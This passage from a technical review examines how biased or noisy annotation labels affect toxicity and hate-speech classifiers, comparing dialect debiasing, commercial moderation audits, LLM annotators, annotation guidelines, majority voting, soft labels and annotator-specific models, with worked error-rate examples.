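On the Founta collection, the rate for tweets in African American English fell by 2.2 to 3.2 points, while accuracy fell by about one point and F1 rose slightly. If the rate for white-aligned tweets stayed at the 4.5% that Sap and colleagues measured, this closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups. Xia and colleagues report rates only for African American English, however, so the classifier may now flag fewer tweets from every group.

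On the Davidson collection, the method made the false positive rate worse. The researchers attribute this to the test data, in which annotators had marked 97% of the tweets in the dialect as toxic, leaving only 49 that could be false positives. With so few, a single tweet changes the rate by about two points. The test data do not explain why the method also failed to help on tweets from outside the collection. When nearly every tweet in a dialect has the same label, hiding the dialect does little to stop a classifier from flagging its words, because each word still predicts the label.

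The adversary also could not remove all information about dialect. Its accuracy at identifying dialect fell by up to ten points, but further training made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse. The words that mark the dialect and the words that annotators consider abusive overlap too much to separate.

Adebayo and colleagues instead estimate how much each training label affects a group's calibration error on the test set, and rank the training examples by that effect. Their 50 highest-ranked examples included 10% to 40% more of the deliberately flipped labels than the top 50 from methods based on loss. Flipping the labels of the top fifth and training a little longer improved calibration for every group, and most for the smallest. The method needs correct test labels for each group, which a developer with biased annotators lacks.

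### Commercial filters and language models

The same groups still fare worse under the systems that moderate posts in 2026, though most of these are not small classifiers trained on one collection of tweets. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words like "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed in coded terms, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The public cannot inspect the training labels of such services, so an outside audit can measure only their output.

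In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) took 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and rewrote each in African American English, using nine documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and the dropped "g" in "-ing". He then asked 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each version was toxic. Because both versions of a message have the same content and their dialect is known, this design rules out most explanations for a gap in the ratings other than dialect, including sampling, errors in estimating dialect and real differences in what people say.

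Eighteen of the 19 models, all from early 2026 or before, called the African American version toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 called it angry more often, by 15 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine. The test used only 20 pairs, and readers might find rewritten messages less natural than real ones. Törnberg did not trace the gap to any training labels. But a classifier trained on the models' judgements will start from labels biased in the same direction as those in the Twitter collections. He adds that checking a model's labels against a small human-labelled sample is unlikely to reveal the problem.

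Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a correction applied while the model is in use. Their method tries to detect texts on which the model's toxicity judgement is likely to vary with the group concerned, and prompts the model to assess those texts again. They report smaller differences between groups, with stable predictions overall. The method does not change the reference labels, so the measured improvement is open to the same doubt as any other fairness test.

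Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation. The test cases included contrasting uses of the same words, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. For each language, they compared each system's ROC AUC with the accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same cases. The system scored lower in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

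They also show that false positive rates can mislead even when the labels are correct. Suppose a system flags 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones in one language, but only 5% of both in another that it handles poorly. Speakers of the second language seem better treated if we look only at false positives, but the system misses 95% of the hate aimed at them. The researchers do not examine the training labels, but note that developers of multilingual moderation models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Any bias in the English labels would then carry over to the other languages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation technology, though they did not test its products.

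## Comparisons of labelling rules and procedures

A developer building a new dataset can try to prevent bad labels instead of repairing them later. The main decisions are what to ask annotators, how many should read each text, how to combine their answers, and whether to use people at all. Researchers have compared options for each decision, but they usually measure agreement or overall accuracy and seldom measure how errors differ between groups.

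### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the labels show the range of opinion, as a survey would. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger et al. argue that most datasets aim for neither, so their labels neither reflect the range of opinion nor follow a consistent rule.

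When annotators apply a shared rule, a split vote means that one of them made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and the project can fix either. If they give their own opinions instead, a split may be a real difference of view, so a low kappa does not by itself indicate bad data.

To test the effect on agreement, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection as hateful or not.

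| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Giving annotators a short definition worked no better than asking for their opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. This fits the very low agreement that earlier studies found among people who had read only Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The published figures imply that the rarer answer made up about a fifth of the labels in both groups and about a sixth in the group with detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines therefore seem to have changed which posts people picked much more than how many they picked.

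The experiment measured only agreement between annotators, who can agree perfectly while following a mistaken guideline. Röttger and colleagues did not check the labels against an independent standard or train a classifier on them.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should be prescriptive, because developers use them to train classifiers that give one answer. It adds that experts may disagree even when they apply criminal law, so no rule removes every borderline case. The three labels that Arhin and colleagues collected for each text are a compromise. These labels mostly matched two automatic toxicity detectors better than the original labels did, but collecting them did not reliably increase agreement among the annotators.

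### One label name, several meanings

Classifiers trained on datasets that share a label name can still give very different answers. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* tests this on GoEmotions, XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). The researchers trained one language model with a separate output for each dataset, then ran all the outputs on the same texts. Of 2,765 BRIGHTER test texts, the output trained on BRIGHTER marked 70.8% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%.

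The two classifiers gave different probabilities but ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Much of the difference in probabilities comes from how common the label was in training. Suppose annotators marked fear in 2% of one dataset's texts and 50% of another's. The odds of fear are 1 to 49 in the first dataset and even in the second, so a correction multiplies the odds from the classifier trained on the first by 49. This raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.84 and leaves the order of the texts unchanged.

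This correction halved the average difference between two outputs' probabilities, from 0.193 to 0.096, across five emotions and every pairing of datasets. Choosing the multiplier to fit the data reduced the difference to 0.076. More flexible corrections that also keep the order reduced it little further.

Recalibrating a model's predicted probabilities cannot correct a wrong ranking of texts. Researchers trained a separate model on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The transferred models scored 0.112 worse than native models, which were trained on the target dataset. Fitting a multiplier on some labelled target texts removed 72% of this excess. But the transferred models also lost 55% of the native models' ability to separate positive texts from negative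 ones, which rescaling cannot restore.

The XED and BRIGHTER outputs disagreed most on surprise. A text by someone with a black eye who was happy to have won ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise in the XED output and near the 5th in the BRIGHTER output. Such differences can reverse a finding. When the researchers compared two collections of tweets from 2016 and 2017, surprise was higher in 2016 in the BRIGHTER output but higher in 2017 in the XED output, even when they compared only ranks.

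The study does not establish that guidelines caused any of these differences, because the datasets also differ in their texts, their lists of emotions and how they combine votes. GoEmotions has a separate category for nervousness, which might have drawn texts away from fear, but adding those texts back to fear barely reduced the gap.

### More texts or more labels per text

Most projects pay for several labels per text and take a majority vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the chance that the vote is right when there are two possible labels and $2N+1$ annotators, each independently right with probability $p$:

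$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i} p^{2N+1-i}(1-p)^i.$$

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right when none of them errs ($0.8^3 = 0.512$) or exactly one does ($3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$). The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate roughly in half, from 20% to 10.4%.

It also triples the cost. According to the theory, uniform noise at rate $a$ reduces the value of a training set by a factor of about $(1-2a)^2$. With money for 12,000 labels, the options are:

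| Labels per text | Texts | Wrong labels | Roughly equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20.0% | 4,320 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10.4% | 2,510 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 5.8% | 1,880 |

By this approximation, if the total number of labels is fixed, labelling each text once is better than having three people vote on it, at any noise rate. Voting raises the correct label's lead by a factor of at most 1.5, which makes each text at most 2.25 times as useful, but it leaves only a third as many texts.

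The calculation treats texts as free. Suppose instead that finding and preparing a text costs three times as much as labelling it. A text then costs 4 units with one label and 8 with five. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the majority of five labels is right 68% of the time, and the same budget buys about two thirds more value with five labels per text than with one. Sheng and colleagues simulated this case on 12 datasets, few of them text, with decision trees as classifiers. Five labels beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

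They also found cases where repeated labelling worked better than labelling new examples, even though the new examples themselves were free. With 100 mushroom records and annotators who were right 60% of the time, buying more labels for the same records was better, but with 50 records and 80% accuracy, labelling new records was better. Repeated labelling helped when the classifier was gaining little from extra examples.

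Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used real annotators' answers to compare three ways of dividing 12,000 annotations among texts. They labelled 12,000 texts once each in the first and 4,000 texts three times each in the second. In the third, targeted version, they labelled 10,000 texts once each, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts with the highest loss. The table gives scores averaged over the models they trained.

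| Task | 12,000 texts, one label | 4,000 texts, three labels | Targeted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Finding an answer in a news article | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Using three labels per text gave the worst results on every task and with every model. Targeted relabelling beat single labels by less than a point, which is within the typical variation between training runs. But relabelling 1,000 random texts did worse than relabelling the suspicious ones, so the choice of texts mattered.

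*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion, provided that annotators' accuracy is above a certain threshold. The balance shifts once adding new texts stops improving the classifier, and that point depends on the task. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), classifiers for news topics in African languages reached 95% of their best score with a median of 800 labels, while classifiers for sentiment in social media posts were still improving when the data ran out. In *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*, Herderich, Lasser and colleagues (2026) describe a project on German tweets in which a classifier stopped improving, and a smaller training set of better examples then helped more than a larger set of worse ones.

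Single labels are less suitable when the disagreement between annotators is of interest. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers need several labels per text to analyse label uncertainty. Even then, each additional vote helps less than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will label emotions in three collections of dialogue. The first extra vote on an item improved the forecast about two and a half to three times as much as the second. In all 15 simulations, spreading the votes over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer.

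### Votes, distributions and individual annotators

For the tweet about setting fire to Fox News, a majority label trains the classifier towards a probability of 0 for "offensive", while a soft label trains it towards 0.4. A developer can also train a model to predict each annotator's answer and then combine the predictions. The method that appears best depends partly on what researchers score it against.

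Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained identical small classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels. They measured each classifier's accuracy against the majority label and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' distribution. If 60% of annotators call a text polite, a classifier that gives "polite" a probability of 0.6 matches them exactly and has a divergence of 0, while one that gives it 0.9 has a divergence of 0.31. Both classifiers choose "polite", so they are equally accurate on that text.

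Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, did something similar with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote a probability for each possible answer, and training rewarded it for coming close to the annotators' distribution. The study measured closeness by Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that runs from 0 to 1, so values in the last column of the table can be compared only within each pair of rows.

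| Task and study | Trained on | Accuracy against majority label | Distance from annotators' distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Singh and colleagues | Majority labels | 51.8% | 0.367 |
| | Soft labels | 55.3% | 0.319 |
| Politeness, Singh and colleagues | Majority labels | 52.0% | 0.430 |
| | Soft labels | 52.0% | 0.361 |
| Sentence pairs, Wu and colleagues | Majority labels | 69.9% | 0.477 |
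| | Soft labels | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Soft labels always brought the classifier closer to the annotators' distribution. This is nearly guaranteed, because the soft-label classifiers trained on the quantity that the last column measures. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 32%, but their figures are 13% for the sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for a set of images, and the average of these is about 20%.

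The gain in accuracy is more informative, and it appeared on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. On the politeness texts, which had about seven annotators each, soft labels made no difference to accuracy. On GoEmotions, Wu and colleagues found only moderate differences. Before any training, their language model had an accuracy of 60.3% on the sentence pairs and a distance of 0.375. Training on majority labels raised its accuracy by almost ten points but moved it further from people's answers.

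Wu and colleagues also gave larger rewards on texts with more disagreement, and they attribute part of the gain to this. By their description, however, training rescales each text's rewards by their spread, which should cancel the extra weight on all but the unanimous texts. That part of the gain may therefore have another cause.

With only three to ten annotators, a soft label is a rough estimate of what a larger population would say. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, therefore pooled the labels of similar posts. Models trained on the pooled labels predicted the distribution of annotators' labels better than models trained on each post's own labels. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers one true label by estimating how reliable each annotator is, was usually close to the worst. The scoring put it at a disadvantage because it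 rewarded reproducing disagreement, which the method is designed to remove.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a single BERT model with a separate output for each of the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus and took the majority of the 18 predictions. This method had an F1 of 59.5 against the annotators' actual majority vote, compared with 57.3 for ordinary training on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator gave an F1 of 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled few posts. The shared model took only about two minutes longer to train than the ordinary one.

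The advantage was less consistent on GoEmotions. The shared model beat ordinary training on two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four of six after the researchers dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer. These differences were all small compared with the variation between runs. In nearly every test, the spread of the predictions tracked real disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of confidence did, so a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports better results than majority voting or modelling annotators individually.

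### Language models as annotators

When one language model labels a whole dataset, it repeats the same mistakes throughout, so they do not cancel out as independent mistakes do. Törnberg's dialect test is the clearest evidence of such a systematic error, and Khan and Misri found that systematic errors harm a classifier more than random ones do. In their guidelines for social scientists, Herderich and colleagues warn that prompting a model with a superficial definition biases later statistics, and recommend doing so only when the labelling instructions are simple.

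Suppose 5% of the comments from each of two groups are abusive. A language model misses a fifth of the abusive comments in both groups, and wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless comments and 11% of the other's. Its labels would give abuse rates of 5.9% and 14.5%. With 100,000 comments from each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 points, so the difference would appear real even though the true rates are the same. Labelling more comments with the same model would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the rates.

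The standard remedy is to have people label a random sample too. Herderich and colleagues list several versions, including prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the rate based on the model's labels for all the comments and adds the average difference between the human and model labels (human minus model) in the sample. If the human labels are correct, the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is.

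The gain from this correction depends on how well the model labels each group. With 400 human labels per group, the corrected estimate in the example has a standard error of 0.85 points for the group that the model labels well, compared with 1.09 from the human labels alone. For the other group, the standard error is 1.6 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. More refined versions of the correction give less weight to a poor model.

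*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that such corrections work better with the model's probabilities than with its single answers. It tests this on three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 items, using a few hundred human labels. Its confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling the human labels, which are assumed to be correct.

People can also check the labels that a model seems unsure of. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model reviews its own labels, and people relabel the ones it flags. The natural budget matches the model's error rate, so if the model is wrong on 15% of items, people can check 15%. With that budget, a classifier trained on the resulting labels still did worse than one trained on fully correct labels, because the model had failed to flag some of its mistakes. Adding a tenth to the budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets.

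### Accuracy and gaps between groups

Labelling more texts once each, targeted relabelling, soft labels and annotator models all raised accuracy in some of these tests, mostly by a few points or less. The experiments by Chen, Singh, Davani and their colleagues do not report error rates by group. The most direct evidence for reducing a group gap at the labelling stage comes from changing the instructions, in an experiment where Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect.

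Extra votes can reduce errors overall but increase them for one group, for example, when annotators mislabel 10% of ordinary comments but wrongly mark as toxic 60% of the harmless comments that contain a certain dialect word.

| Comments | One label | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments, share mislabelled | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Harmless comments with the dialect word, share mislabelled | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

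Majority voting can reduce the overall error rate while increasing errors for one group. In a hypothetical dataset, annotators mislabel 60% of harmless comments containing a certain dialect word as harmful, and they mislabel 10% of all other comments. If one comment in 20 is a harmless one with the word, a majority vote of three independent annotators cuts the overall error rate from 12.5% to 5.9%. The project's quality report would show a clear improvement, but speakers of the dialect would be worse off, because the error rate on harmless comments with the word would rise from 60% to about 65%. Soft labels would not remove this error, but they would keep the probability of the harmful label at about 0.6 instead of raising it. Recruiting annotators who know the dialect would reduce the 60% error rate.

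Majority voting also overrules some annotators more often than others. About 80% of the annotators of SBIC, the collection of offensive jokes and remarks, identified as white. Arhin and colleagues found that 17.4% of its Black annotators had disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of its white annotators. The comparison is rough, because annotators who label more texts have more chances to disagree.

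The annotator model that Davani and colleagues trained disagreed with the ordinary classifier on 1,945 Gab posts. Their percentages imply that it corrected about 1,130 false alarms, many of them on posts that contained slurs or the names of social groups, and introduced about 240 new ones. It also missed about 430 hateful posts that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught about 150 that the ordinary classifier had missed. Using the annotator model instead would probably help people who mention their own group and harm people who are targets of hate.

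Annotator models also let a developer give more weight to the predicted answers of people who know a dialect or belong to the group under attack. A standard test would then penalise the classifier for every departure from the majority label. Before using such a classifier, a developer would have to decide whose answers belong in the test set.
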